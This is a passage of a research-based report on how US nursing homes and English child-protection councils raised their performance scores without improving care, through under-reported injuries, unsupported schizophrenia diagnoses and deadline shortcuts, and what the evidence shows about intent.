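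Location need not explain the whole gap. For-profit homes may also have more short-stay residents, and homes report those residents' falls less often. For-profit homes may also be more common in states where reporting is poor. Several modest differences like these could add up to most of the gap. The ownership figures are what we would expect if a profit motive were at work, but they are not good evidence of one without an analysis that allows for all of these factors at once.

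### Homes that report one injury and miss another

Sanghavi and Chen found that states whose nursing homes reported a larger share of long-stay residents' falls tended to report a smaller share of those residents' pressure ulcers. For every 10 percentage points more of the falls reported, about 4 percentage points fewer of the pressure ulcers were reported (slope −0.42, 95 percent confidence interval −0.68 to −0.16). If managers were hiding injuries to improve their ratings, homes that hid one type should tend to hide the other, since both count toward the stars. States whose homes were good at reporting pressure ulcers in long-stay residents also tended to be good at reporting them in short-stay residents (slope 0.23). Homes therefore seem to have reporting habits for particular injuries rather than one general level of honesty.

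Reporting rates also varied with the homes' racial makeup, but in opposite directions for falls and pressure ulcers. In homes that reported under half of their serious falls, 16 percent of residents were Black, compared with 8 percent in homes that reported over 80 percent of them. For pressure ulcers, 16.5 percent of residents were Black in the homes with the worst reporting, compared with 20.2 percent in the homes with the best.

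Sanghavi and Chen's explanation begins with how often staff see each injury. In homes with a similar racial makeup, white residents went to the hospital for serious falls more than twice as often as Black residents, while Black residents went for severe pressure ulcers about twice as often as white residents. American nursing homes are largely segregated, so staff in one home may see many falls and few ulcers, while staff in another see the reverse. Homes that saw an injury more often reported a larger share of cases. The third of homes with the fewest hospital admissions for pressure ulcers reported 57 percent of them, and the third with the most reported 67 percent. For falls, the figures were 62 and 68 percent.

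This doesn't fit well with a plan to protect the ratings, because homes with many pressure ulcers have the most to gain by hiding them. A more likely explanation is that staff get better at filling in an item they use often. Homes that reported either injury well also had more registered-nurse hours, which again suggests that reporting depends partly on whether staff have time to do it properly.

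But familiarity does not explain everything. For-profit homes had more frequent falls yet reported a smaller share of them, according to *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, the law firm AGG's summary of the Inspector General's findings. The negative slope comes from state averages, which could hide some individual homes that deliberately leave out both types of injury. Sanghavi and Chen note only that most of their patterns also appeared when they compared individual homes.

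### Published and unpublished infections

*Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* (Chen, Gleason and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the motive directly. Homes record urinary tract infections and pneumonia in the same section of the MDS. CMS publishes the rate of urinary tract infections among long-stay residents and counts it toward star ratings, but it does not publish a pneumonia rate. If homes leave out infections to protect their ratings, they should leave out urinary tract infections more often than pneumonia.

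The researchers found 249,906 hospital admissions for urinary infections and 183,139 for pneumonia among nursing-home residents from 2011 to 2017. For long-stay residents, homes had reported 19.2 percent of the urinary infections and 70.6 percent of the pneumonia cases. Much of this gap arises because the researchers checked different assessments for the two conditions. They looked for urinary infections on the discharge assessment, but homes generally did not have to record pneumonia there, so the researchers looked for it on the first assessment after the resident came back. When they also counted urinary infections reported on that later assessment, the rate rose to 54.7 percent, although some of those entries may refer to new infections.

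That leaves a gap of 15.9 percentage points, which could still have an innocent explanation. A home can record a urinary infection only if the diagnosis, symptom, laboratory finding and treatment all meet the form's rules, while the pneumonia item is simpler. Hospitals also sometimes diagnose urinary infections in older patients who have bacteria in their urine but no symptoms. Short-stay residents are a useful comparison because the same rules apply to them but CMS doesn't publish either of their infection rates.

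| Residents | Urinary infections reported | Pneumonia reported | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-stay (neither rate published) | 62.4% | 66.0% | 3.6 points |
| Long-stay (only urinary infections published) | 54.7% | 70.6% | 15.9 points |

The gap is 12.3 points wider for the residents whose urinary infections count toward the stars. If the form's rules alone caused the gap, it should be about the same for both groups, so publication probably did make homes less likely to report these infections. However, the groups differ in other ways that might affect the result. Pneumonia, unlike urinary infections, could also raise what Medicare paid the home, so part of the difference may come from homes having a reason to report pneumonia rather than to hide urinary infections.

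Chen and colleagues also checked whether homes were recording infections in a place where they would not hurt their ratings. The assessment has a free-text section for other diagnoses, which CMS does not use for its published measures. Homes had entered 1.5 percent of urinary infections among long-stay residents there instead of in the item CMS uses. But they did the same with 3.8 percent of pneumonia cases, where it did not help their ratings, so this looks like ordinary misfiling.

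HHS OIG found that nursing homes did not report 27 percent of long-stay residents' falls and 54 percent of short-stay residents' falls. Only long-stay residents' falls count toward the stars, so homes protecting their ratings should have left out more of those. This is the opposite of the result for infections. The 2011 to 2015 data showed a similar difference even though they included only residents who had returned to the home after the hospital, so a lower return rate among short-stay residents probably doesn't explain it. Staff may know long-stay residents better. Whatever the reason, it affected which falls homes reported much more than the star rating did.

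### What staff and the industry say

Davila, Shippee and colleagues (2019) interviewed 110 staff members and 34 policy and industry leaders, and observed work at 12 homes in three states, for *Ins, Outs, and Unintended Consequences of the CMS Nursing Home Quality Measures*. Staff generally regarded the measures as important signs of quality, but thought some were better than others. They had trouble with the definitions of certain measures, such as those for pain and physical restraints. They also described conflicts between measures that reward safety and their residents' freedom. For example, a home can prevent some falls by discouraging a frail resident from walking, but she may prefer to take the risk.

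In the full paper, *Inside the Black Box of Improving on Nursing Home Quality Measures* (2021), Davila and colleagues concluded that most homes were trying to improve their care and "not merely" their scores. This counts against the idea that homes treat the ratings purely as paperwork. It is much weaker evidence of how often anyone hides an injury, because the sample was only 12 homes and a nurse who had falsified an assessment would be unlikely to tell a visiting researcher.

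The complaint about unclear definitions also has some merit for falls. CMS changed its definitions of a fall and a major injury in October 2025, and AAPACN, an association for the nurses who coordinate these assessments, acknowledged that many of its members had questions about how to apply them. The new list of major injuries includes internal injuries, amputations and crush injuries, according to *A Fresh Look at Falls* (2026), an article from PALTmed, a professional association for long-term care medicine. The list excludes fractures that doctors confirm resulted from disease in the bone rather than from the fall.

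Even an honest assessor can find that last rule hard to apply. If an old woman with cancer in her hip is found on the floor with a broken leg, the bone may have given way before she fell. But confusion about the 2025 rules cannot explain falls that homes left out between 2011 and 2023. A nurse trainer told PALTmed that the earlier definition had stayed the same for many years. That definition plainly included broken bones. The researchers also counted only cases where the hospital had coded a fall as the cause. Unclear definitions more plausibly explain a missing entry about pain than a missing broken hip.

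### How much is deliberate?

The infection figures allow a rough estimate of how much under-reporting comes from the ratings. Homes failed to report 45.3 percent of long-stay residents' urinary infections, even with the second chance. If publication accounts for 12.3 of those points, it explains a little over a quarter of the missing infections. The share could be larger if, as Chen and colleagues suggest, homes that get used to leaving out long-stay residents' urinary infections also leave out other residents'. It could be smaller if long-stay residents' infections are harder to record for some other reason. There is no comparable estimate for falls, which homes under-reported less for long-stay residents than for short-stay residents.

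Even the misreporting that the ratings cause may not be deliberate. A home loses points for a fall it records and usually suffers no penalty for one it leaves out. Its manager therefore has little reason to fix a careless discharge-assessment routine that misses falls, but good reason to fix one that records too many. Over time, the home could end up reporting too few falls without anyone telling a nurse to leave one out. This is only a possible explanation, but it fits both the effect of publication and the large amount of carelessness.

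CMS suspects that some homes misreport on purpose. In its reply to HHS OIG, it acknowledged that homes may keep records in a way that avoids triggering the quality measures. Its inspectors are supposed to refer a home for investigation if they find inaccurate entries for at least three residents and signs that the person who made them knew they were wrong. The national studies contain no evidence that staff knew their entries were wrong, so they cannot show how much of the under-reporting is falsification.

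The studies come closest to showing intent when they compare homes' bills with the same homes' assessments. Chen and colleagues found 711,993 bills on which a nursing home had listed a urinary infection, and in 21 percent of these cases the home did not report the infection on any assessment from the same billing period. Someone at the home must have known about the infection. But the person who prepares the bill may not be the nurse who fills in the assessment. Homes also left 18 percent of the pneumonia cases listed on their bills off their assessments, although CMS published no pneumonia rate that they could have been trying to protect.

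## How else can a nursing home raise its score without improving care?

Besides leaving injuries off forms, a nursing home can raise its score by reporting a diagnosis that removes a resident from one of the measures, bringing in extra staff during inspections, or sending patients to the hospital before they count toward a measure. The evidence of intent is much stronger for the diagnoses than for the unreported falls, because staff at several homes told federal inspectors that they had added diagnoses to improve the rating.

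### Diagnosing residents out of the count

Antipsychotic drugs treat schizophrenia and similar disorders. They also sedate people, and some nursing homes use them to control residents with dementia who are agitated or wander. The Food and Drug Administration has not approved them for dementia and warns that they raise the risk of death in elderly patients who have it. CMS began publishing the share of each home's residents on antipsychotics in 2012 and added it to the star ratings in 2015.

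Some residents need these drugs, so CMS leaves residents out of the measure if the home reports that they have schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease. Until January 2026, CMS accepted the home's report even if nothing else in the resident's records supported it. CMS then began checking these diagnoses against claims.

Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents and gives antipsychotics to 20 of them, none of whom has one of the three conditions. The home then reports that six of the 20 have schizophrenia. Those six drop out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

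Before: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

After: (20 − 6) ÷ (100 − 6) = 14 ÷ 94 = 14.9%

The published rate has fallen by about a quarter, though all 20 residents still take the drug. Two more diagnoses would lower the rate to 12 ÷ 92, or 13.0 percent, a total fall of 35 percent.

That is slightly more than the national fall that CMS's own campaign seemed to achieve. In 2012 CMS launched a partnership with nursing homes and advocacy groups to reduce antipsychotic use in dementia care. Over the next five years, potentially inappropriate use (use by residents without any of the three conditions) fell by 33 percent among long-term residents. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* (Chen and Grabowski, 2023) cites this figure from earlier research and examines how far the homes' reports could be trusted.

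### How many diagnoses lack support

Chen and Grabowski studied 238,778 long-stay residents of 15,684 homes in 2018 and 2019, drawn from a random fifth of Medicare members aged 65 and over. For each three-month period a resident spent in a home, they compared the MDS with the prescriptions and diagnoses in Medicare claims.

Claims showed an antipsychotic prescription in 211,745 of these periods, and homes failed to report the drug in 12.2 percent of them, a much smaller share than for falls. That share may overstate what homes hid, because the MDS covers only the past seven days, while the researchers counted prescriptions that covered any part of the past 30. If a resident had recently stopped taking the drug, a correct report could be counted as an omission. Homes also reported antipsychotics in 30,380 periods with no matching prescription, which made their total slightly higher than the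 total in the claims. But an earlier study that Chen and Grabowski cite found that reported use was about 1 percentage point below prescriptions per quarter, and that the gap widened after 2012.

The diagnoses matched the claims much less often. Homes reported schizophrenia in 94,275 periods, but only 54.8 percent of these had a supporting diagnosis in the previous year's claims. The share was 46.5 percent for Tourette's syndrome and 72.4 percent for Huntington's disease, both of which were rare.

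Chen and Grabowski then looked at the periods in which both sources agreed that a resident was taking an antipsychotic.

| Where one of the three conditions appears | Share of antipsychotic use | Did it count toward the home's rate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 61.3% | Yes |
| MDS and claims | 20.8% | No |
| MDS only | 16.2% | No |
| Claims only | 1.7% | Yes |

Only 63 percent of this antipsychotic use counted toward the homes' rates. If CMS had excluded use only when the diagnosis also appeared in claims, 79 percent would have counted, raising the homes' reported use by about a quarter.

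The bottom two rows also allow a rough test of motive. Mismatches that helped the home's rate (MDS only) were more than nine times as common as mismatches that hurt it (claims only).

However, the claims are incomplete, which would produce some of the same imbalance. A resident whose schizophrenia has been stable for decades may go a year without the diagnosis appearing on a medical bill. Records from private Medicare plans have gaps, and Chen and Grabowski found that claims were less likely to support the diagnoses of these plans' members. Chen and Grabowski also suggest that homes may have started assessing residents with dementia more carefully, or documenting their reasons for prescribing.

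Missing bills would not explain how quickly unsupported diagnoses increased. HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) counted residents aged 65 and over whom homes reported as having schizophrenia, but who had no such diagnosis in their claims for that year or the year before. Their number rose 194 percent, from 6,465 in 2015 to 19,009 in 2019, while the total number of residents reported with schizophrenia rose only 35 percent. The increase in unsupported diagnoses began as CMS added the antipsychotic measure to the star ratings, and symptoms of schizophrenia rarely first appear in old age.

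The 19,009 residents average little more than one per home, so unsupported diagnoses cannot have changed the typical home's rate much. But in 99 homes, at least a fifth of residents had one. Of these homes, 88 percent were for-profit, compared with about 70 percent of homes nationally. HHS OIG describes one five-star home that reported 36 residents with schizophrenia in 2019. Only three had the diagnosis in their claims, and 29 of the 36 were on antipsychotics, which did not count against the home.

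The burden may also fall unevenly by race. Shekinah Fashaw-Walters, a University of Minnesota researcher, found that schizophrenia diagnoses had risen among Black residents compared with white residents (Fortune, 2023).

### Did drug use really fall?

Relabeling residents cannot explain most of the national decline. HHS OIG also tracked the prescriptions that pharmacies filled for long-stay residents, which don't depend on what a home enters in the MDS. The share of residents with an antipsychotic prescription fell from 31 percent in 2011 to 22 percent in 2019, a drop of 29 percent. The years and residents differ somewhat from those behind the 33 percent figure, but homes clearly gave fewer people these drugs.

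Residents may not have been much better off, because the share prescribed an anticonvulsant rose from 28 to 40 percent over the same years. Anticonvulsants are epilepsy drugs that also affect mood and behavior, and the antipsychotic measure doesn't count them. The share of residents on any psychotropic drug (one that affects mental processes and behavior) stayed at about 80 percent.

Some homes may have replaced a drug that hurt their rating with anticonvulsants, which didn't affect it. But anticonvulsants also treat some kinds of nerve pain, so doctors may have had good reasons to prescribe more of them. HHS OIG did not review medical records and could not say how many of the new prescriptions were substitutes.

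### What staff told inspectors

By 2016, CMS had noticed that some homes were reporting schizophrenia to improve their ratings, and it began sending inspectors to investigate. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) draws on 40 of the resulting inspection reports, from 2018 to 2021. The investigators chose reports partly because they described this problem, so the sample cannot show how common it is. They also relied on the inspectors' accounts without verifying them. But the inspectors had interviewed staff, many of whom spoke frankly about what they had done.

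One director of nursing acknowledged that her home routinely added schizophrenia diagnoses when its antipsychotic rate was high. Another said everyone knew "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". At one home, the published rate fell from more than 80 percent to 5 percent within a few years as staff systematically added diagnoses. If 80 of a home's 100 residents took antipsychotics, it would have to diagnose 79 of those 80 with schizophrenia to get a similar drop without changing any prescriptions. The published rate would then cover only the other 21 residents, one of whom takes the drug.

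Some homes did this routinely. Their software alerted nurses to any resident who had an antipsychotic prescription but no schizophrenia diagnosis, or staff printed lists of names and gave them to clinicians. A nurse practitioner at one home added the diagnosis to dozens of records in a single day. CMS lets homes correct errors in assessments they have already sent. Staff at several homes used this process to add schizophrenia to old assessments, telling CMS they were fixing data-entry mistakes.

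In some cases, the company that owned the home gave the instructions. Company officials told staff at two homes to report schizophrenia for residents who took antipsychotics and had any of more than 200 other conditions, including epilepsy, alcoholism and coma. Staff at another home said their director of nursing refused to sign off on assessments until they added a schizophrenia diagnosis, even when they strongly objected.

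Some of these entries were falsified. During one week, nurses at one home sent in corrections reporting schizophrenia for at least five residents, although there was no evidence that any clinician had diagnosed them with it. Other cases are less clear-cut. One medical director diagnosed schizophrenia in a 77-year-old resident he had not seen or evaluated, and acknowledged doing so because he had prescribed antipsychotics. A nurse who enters that diagnosis in the MDS is accurately copying the medical record, so an auditor who compares the two will find that they match.

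A schizophrenia diagnosis can also keep the pharmacist from questioning an antipsychotic prescription. The pharmacist must review each resident's medical record at least once a month and question any antipsychotic prescribed without a proper reason. Some staff added the diagnosis before this review to avoid the question.

A false diagnosis can harm the resident in ways that an unrecorded fall may not. HHS OIG found that homes treated some residents with dementia as though they had schizophrenia, and so did not give them suitable dementia care. Staff sometimes attributed symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia before anyone had examined the resident properly. A psychiatric physician assistant complained that the diagnosis follows people forever.

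Relatives could have objected to the schizophrenia diagnoses, but homes did not tell them. One court-appointed guardian, who had to report to a judge the following month, did not know that her 78-year-old ward now had one. When CMS announced audits of these diagnoses in January 2023, officials said the agency had no plans to notify the relatives of residents with wrong diagnoses, according to Fortune.

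### Extra staff for the inspectors

*The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation* describes how CMS updated a home's staffing rating with each routine inspection while it still used the two-week staffing form. Two well-staffed weeks could therefore support a home's rating for about a year. Nobody could check staffing in the other fifty weeks until homes began submitting daily payroll records.

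Those records show that homes bring in more staff for inspections. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, Chen and Dillender (2025) compared staffing at more than 15,000 homes around each inspection with staffing at the same home one to three months earlier or later. They adjusted for the year, month and day of the week.

Nurses' hours began to rise about ten days before the inspection ended and peaked the day before it ended. On that day, the average home had 10.2 more nurse hours than usual (8.0 percent) and 6.6 more nurse assistant hours (3.4 percent). Total staff hours rose by 23.6 (5.9 percent), or about three extra eight-hour shifts. The day after the inspection, hours fell to slightly below their usual level.

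Most of the extra nursing hours came from the homes' own employees rather than temporary workers. Homes also gave more flu and pneumonia vaccinations around inspections, but the increase in vaccination rates faded within about two weeks as new patients replaced vaccinated ones.

These figures cannot show how much homes inflated the old two-week form. The payroll records start in 2017, and CMS stopped using the form for ratings in spring 2018, so for most of the period they cover, homes had extra staff on duty to impress inspectors rather than to raise the numbers on the form. If homes behaved similarly in earlier years, their two-week averages would have been too high by less than 6 percent, because the increase was much smaller at the start of the two weeks than at its peak. But homes may have inflated their numbers more when the form determined their stars.

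It is also unclear whether homes knew the inspectors were coming. The gap between inspections averages 390 days but varies widely. Chen and Dillender had reliable dates only for the end of each inspection, so they could not tell whether the extra staff arrived before or after the inspectors. A manager might call in more nurses once inspectors arrive, so that some can answer questions and find records while others look after the residents.

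That probably explains part of the increase. But hours rose more at for-profit homes, at homes with poor previous ratings and in areas with more competition, which suggests that many homes also wanted to look better than usual. Hours also rose more where nurses were easier to find, so a small increase may only mean that a home couldn't find extra nurses.

Inspection ratings remain useful despite this. Chen and Dillender used 5.6 million Medicare cases to test whether patients lived longer in homes with better ratings. Healthier patients might choose better homes, so the researchers relied on the fact that people are more likely to go to a home with an above-average inspection rating if they live closer to one. Patients who went to a better-rated home because it was closer were 0.8 percentage points less likely to die within 90 days, a reduction of about 5 percent. The link was stronger among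 homes that added fewer staff for inspections. Families can therefore learn something from comparing two homes' inspection ratings, although neither home will usually be as well staffed as it was during its inspection.

### Staffing at weekends

Staffing changes more between weekdays and weekends than it does around inspections. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) tracked about 15,650 homes from 2017 to 2018. Total staffing was about 17 percent lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered-nurse staffing was 38 percent lower. A home can therefore report its average hours truthfully and still have far fewer nurses on a Sunday.

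Staffing also varies a lot during the week. *Daily Variation in Nursing Home Staffing and Its Association With Quality Measures* (Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 13,000 homes and counts the days when staffing was more than 20 percent below the home's own yearly average. The average home had 116 such days a year for registered nurses and 22 for nurse assistants. Homes with steadier staffing tended to have better ratings for inspections and quality measures.

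Most of this variation need not be gaming. The average home in the study had about 90 residents and 0.41 registered-nurse hours per resident per day, which is fewer than five eight-hour shifts. If one nurse calls in sick, the home's hours for that day fall more than 20 percent below its average. Homes may also schedule less work for weekends, such as admitting new patients. Still, a family that sees only the average can't tell a home with steady staffing from one that is often short of nurses. When Mukamel and colleagues ranked homes once by average nurse-assistant hours and again by how much those hours varied, the two rankings had little in common.

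### Moving patients in and out of the hospital

Some of a nursing home's quality measures include short-stay patients only after they have stayed for a minimum time. If a frail patient seems likely to do badly, the home can improve its score by sending her back to the hospital before she reaches the cutoff.

Konetzka, Polsky and Werner (2013), in *Shipping out instead of shaping up*, tested whether homes did this when CMS began publishing quality measures in 2002. They studied patients nationwide who entered a nursing home from a hospital between 1999 and 2005. After publication began, more of these patients returned to the hospital before the cutoff.

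The researchers concluded that homes were sending higher-risk patients back to the hospital to improve their scores. Hospitals might instead have started to discharge sicker patients, who were more likely to need to go back, so the researchers used several comparisons designed to separate the effect of publication from other changes like this one. The results predate the star ratings. Today's ratings also include measures of hospital use, so a home that sends a patient to the hospital to protect one measure may lose points on another.

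Homes also seem to send a few residents away during inspections. Chen and Dillender studied temporary discharges, in which a resident leaves and returns to a nursing home within two weeks. These peaked at 4.3 percent above usual around inspections, and nearly all of the additional residents discharged went to a hospital and came back to the same home. New admissions fell by as much as 9 percent. Having fewer residents gives a home more staff per resident.

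The average home has 0.23 temporary discharges a day, so an increase of 4.3 percent means only about one additional resident per 100 homes on the peak day. Chen and Dillender found that the sickest residents did not account for most of the increase. This is evidence against the explanation that staff were paying more attention during the inspection and so noticed more residents who needed the hospital. The fall in admissions is easier to excuse, since a home busy with inspectors has less time to settle in new patients.

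Measures of hospital use create the opposite incentive. A home can lower its hospitalization rate by treating a resident's pneumonia well enough that she doesn't need a hospital, but it can lower the rate just as much by not calling an ambulance for a resident who does need one. If the home doesn't send a resident with a broken hip to the hospital, there is also no hospital bill, so researchers who use bills to find unreported falls will miss her fall.

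## What did performance targets do to child protection in England?

England's councils, which are responsible for protecting children from abuse, have mostly reported how quickly their social workers finish each piece of work, whereas nursing homes report how often their residents come to harm. After the government introduced deadlines in 2000, social workers finished their work faster for several years. But researchers who sat with them found that busy teams often met the deadlines by turning cases away or leaving most of the form blank. Councils that were better at meeting the deadlines did not have fewer children referred again. A later deadline, for court cases about where a child should live, worked much better.

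### The measures and how to meet them

A case usually began with a referral, in which a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbor told the council about a child. Staff had one day to decide how to respond. If they decided on an initial assessment, a social worker had to see the child and finish the assessment within seven days (later ten). More complicated cases went on to a core assessment, a fuller study of the family with a limit of 35 days. Children at risk of serious harm went onto the child protection register or, in later years, received a child protection plan.

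The government also collected figures on how many child protection plans had lasted more than two years when they ended, and how many new plans were for children who had already had one. These were indicators rather than deadlines. *A study of performance indicators and Ofsted ratings in English child protection* (Hood, Grant and colleagues, 2016) lists them among the main published measures of children's services. Ofsted, the national inspectorate, considers some of these measures when it rates a council.

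| Measure | What a good figure should mean | How to get one without making a child safer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial assessments finished on time | A social worker soon sees a child who may be in danger | Close the case after one short visit, or decide not to assess it |
| Core assessments finished on time | The council soon understands what is wrong in the family | Sign the form before the school or the doctor has replied |
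| Few plans lasting over two years | Families get help that works | End the plan in its 23rd month, whatever is happening at home |
| Few new plans for children who had one before | The first plan solved the problem | Refuse the child a second plan, or never end the first |

Suppose a council starts 100 initial assessments in a month and finishes 70 on time. If it had turned away 15 of the 30 families whose assessments ran late, its on-time rate would have been 82 percent (70 ÷ 85) instead of 70 percent, even though it finished no assessment sooner. Nursing homes did much the same when they gave residents diagnoses that excluded them from the antipsychotic measure.

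National figures do not necessarily rule this out on a large scale. Councils assessed a growing share of their referrals for 12 years, until 2013, but that share also depends on what a council counts as a referral. In one team that researchers visited, the leader had told staff to log referrals only as "contacts" unless somebody needed to take on the case.

The two measures of plans partly check each other, because a council that ends plans too early should see more children return to them. Over the years to 2014, the share of plans lasting more than two years fell, and from 2010 the share of repeat plans rose steeply. This is consistent with councils ending plans too soon. But Hood and colleagues found no significant correlation between a council's rate of repeat plans and any of its other measures, so there is no sign that repeat plans were more common in councils with shorter plans.

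### Inside the assessment teams

Two papers concluded that fixed deadlines and heavy record-keeping pushed social workers into unsafe shortcuts. *The Chiasmus of Design*, by Wastell, White and Broadhurst, describes fieldwork that began in 2007 in a London borough, an English county, a northern metropolitan borough, a smaller English authority and a rural Welsh one. The researchers observed 15 initial-assessment teams, spending about 240 days on observation and analysis, and held 60 interviews and 10 focus groups. *Performing 'Initial Assessment'*, by Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues (2010), reports two years of similar fieldwork.

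The shortcuts began with the one-day limit on referrals. Teams received from 80 to well over 300 referrals a month, and in four of the five areas this was far more than they could manage. One team leader described having 50 contacts in her inbox to clear by the end of the day, and said her team was looking to close cases, not open them. Teams sent referrals back with a request for more information, or passed them to another agency.

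When staff were short of time, they relied on rules of thumb. Some teams routinely treated anonymous referrals as malicious. Staff told the researchers that they routinely took no further action on children over 13, reasoning that a child who had lived with a problem for so long must be resilient. In one area, the first two reports of domestic violence in a family each led to an automatic letter to the parents, and only a third led to a visit.

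The rule about anonymous callers had already contributed to the death of Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old whose great-aunt and the aunt's partner killed her in London in 2000. A family friend who wanted to remain anonymous had referred her twice. The public inquiry into her death criticized social workers for assuming that anonymous calls were malicious, and it led to much of the later tightening of procedures.

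Teams also found ways to shorten assessments. After a grandmother reported concerns about a baby, one team leader phoned the family's health visitor, a nurse who checks on young children at home. The nurse had seen the baby recently and thought things were not as bad as the grandmother claimed, so the team closed the case. Another manager pointed out that the form had a question about whether the child had been seen but not about who had seen her, so a social worker could answer yes if a teacher had. The social worker who described this exchange considered an assessment pointless if she had not seen the children herself.

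The form usually ran to ten pages, with more than twenty boxes for free text. Social workers in all five areas dealt with it by filling in the front, which covered the referral, and the back, which covered the decision, and skipping the pages in between about the child. The researchers read 65 of these records in one area and found it very hard to get a picture of any child. For families with several children, staff pasted the same text into each child's record. In the busiest teams, students sometimes wrote up cases they knew nothing about.

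When seven days were not enough, some teams logged the assessment as complete but kept the case open to find out more. This shortcut probably made children safer, although it is strictly speaking falsification, since the social worker knows the assessment is unfinished. An inspector could catch such a team by comparing the log with the case notes, but the same check would find nothing wrong with a team that really had finished in seven days after a single hurried visit.

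Teams that reported honestly had no way to record why they had missed a deadline. In a summary for the magazine *Community Care*, Sue White and her colleagues quote a manager whose staff had made several visits to homes where nobody let them in. The computer system had no box for this, so the statistics showed only that the council was late.

The fieldwork is good evidence that these shortcuts existed in several very different places, but much weaker evidence of how common they were, because the researchers did not count them. They also concentrated on teams under pressure and admit to writing in a deliberately polemical tone. Teams with fewer referrals and more staff did not depend on shortcuts in the same way, which suggests that workload was partly responsible. An overloaded team would have had to ration its time even without a deadline, although it might have spent that time on different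 children.

The researchers also could not show that children were harmed as a result. They did find that many open cases had gone through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before the council took them on. This pattern could result from hasty early assessments or from families' problems getting worse.

### Three kinds of gaming

*What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, describes three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet factories. Managers held back production because planners based next year's target on this year's output. Performance clustered around the target because a factory gained nothing by beating it. Managers also neglected whatever the planners did not measure, especially quality.

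The fieldwork in child protection includes no examples of holding back. This makes sense, because every council had the same seven-day limit, and doing well one year did not shorten a council's limit the next. Nationally, the share of work finished on time rose until 2007 and then leveled off at about 80 percent. Holding back could produce that plateau, but so could families being away or refusing to open the door.

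Clustering just before the deadline is more likely. A manager with a seven-day limit has a strong reason to finish a difficult assessment by day seven, but little reason to finish an easy one on day two. An assessment that misses the limit counts as late however much longer it takes. The social workers described rushing to finish in time, but the published figures give only the percentage of assessments that met the deadline. Checking for clustering would require the number of days each one took.

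Most of the shortcuts involved neglecting work that nobody measured, such as filling in the middle pages of the form, spending time with the child, or helping a struggling family before things became dangerous. In *Children's services in the iron cage of performance management*, Wastell, White and colleagues (2010) found that social workers tended to obey the letter of the rules without believing in them, and called this "Švejkism" after the soldier in Jaroslav Hašek's satirical novel.

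Bevan and Hood treat manipulated data separately because the organization has missed its target and is concealing that. They include both exploiting a vague definition and making up data. The manager who counted a teacher's sighting of a child exploited a vague definition, and the teams that logged unfinished assessments as complete entered false data.

### What Haringey told the inspectors

Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old boy whom the press called Baby P, died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007 after months of abuse. Welfare professionals had visited him 60 times, according to the BBC's *Baby P authority 'misled Ofsted'*. The number of visits alone would have suggested that the council was looking after him well. A few weeks after his death, Ofsted rated the council "good".

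In December 2008, after the trial over the death of Peter Connelly (Baby P), Ofsted's chief inspector, Christine Gilbert, said that Haringey had misled her inspectors with false data. Klaushofer (2008), in *False children's services data is not common, says Ofsted chief*, ties the false data to a 2006 review, but Gilbert told a parliamentary committee that she stood by the 2006 inspection and that the misleading one was in 2007, when inspectors had worked mainly from figures the council sent them. The later date fits better with the BBC's account.

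Gilbert told the committee, for example, that Haringey had listed how many families each social worker was responsible for when it should have listed how many children. If a social worker has ten families with an average of two and a half children each, she has 25 children to protect, but the council's figure would be ten, and inspectors would conclude that she had plenty of time for each child.

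Counting families could have been an honest mistake, so this does not show that anyone at the council meant to deceive the inspectors. Gilbert opposed penalties for professionals who supply misleading information, and thought people so closely involved in a case would find it hard to judge their own work objectively. She also had an interest in the matter, because the council's bad data helped to explain why her inspectors had got the rating wrong.

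A whistleblower later claimed that Ofsted had secretly changed Haringey's 2008 assessment from "good" to "inadequate" after the case became a scandal, according to The Independent's *Ofsted are accused of changing Haringey report*. CYP Now's *Ofsted denies altering Haringey inspection report* reports that Ofsted denied manipulating the result or pressuring its inspectors.

Gilbert thought most councils had filled in their returns honestly, though she accepted that others could be manipulating their ratings. She wrote to the chief executive of every council asking them to confirm that their data was accurate. This was a weak check because the councils were vouching for their own figures. Ofsted's plan to visit without warning and spend more time talking to frontline staff was more promising, because a social worker with 25 children on her caseload would know that and could tell inspectors.

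### The case against fixed deadlines

In June 2010 a new government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review the child protection system. In *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011), she recommended abolishing the fixed timescales for assessments because they "distort practice". She still thought speed mattered, but wanted it to apply to the whole process of helping a child. An assessment finished on day seven does little for a family that then waits six months for help.

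According to the review's first report, from October 2010, the government had good reason to introduce the deadlines, because social workers were letting cases drift while children may have been in danger. Munro thought the deadlines caused trouble because the government made them performance indicators and judged councils on them through national inspections. Managers came to worry more about meeting the deadlines than about the quality of the assessments. Munro also warned that there had never been a golden age of child protection, since each reform was a response to serious failings.

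Munro's review should not count as independent confirmation of the fieldwork, because Sue White belonged to the group that advised Munro, and both White and David Wastell were on the review's panel on computer systems. Much of Munro's other evidence came from people who chose to respond to consultations, including about 550 who answered a survey, and people who are unhappy with a system are more likely to respond. Munro also met 250 children and young people. The Children's Commissioner told the review that children were distressed at how impersonal the service was and wanted a social worker who would stay with them and listen.

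The government accepted part of her argument. In 2013 it replaced the initial and core assessments with a single one, due within 45 days of referral. Social workers had more time and more freedom in how to use it, but councils still had to report the percentage of assessments completed on time. Hood and colleagues call the change "somewhat half-hearted". The government had cut the amount of official guidance, but in their view the indicators and inspections still emphasised following procedures.

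### Did the indicators track quality?

Hood and colleagues combined national data on England's 152 councils from 2001 to 2014, leaving out the City of London and the Isles of Scilly because they are small and unusual. They used the share of children referred again within 12 months as a sign that the council had not solved the problem the first time. If the deadlines made children safer, councils that met them more often should have had fewer re-referrals.

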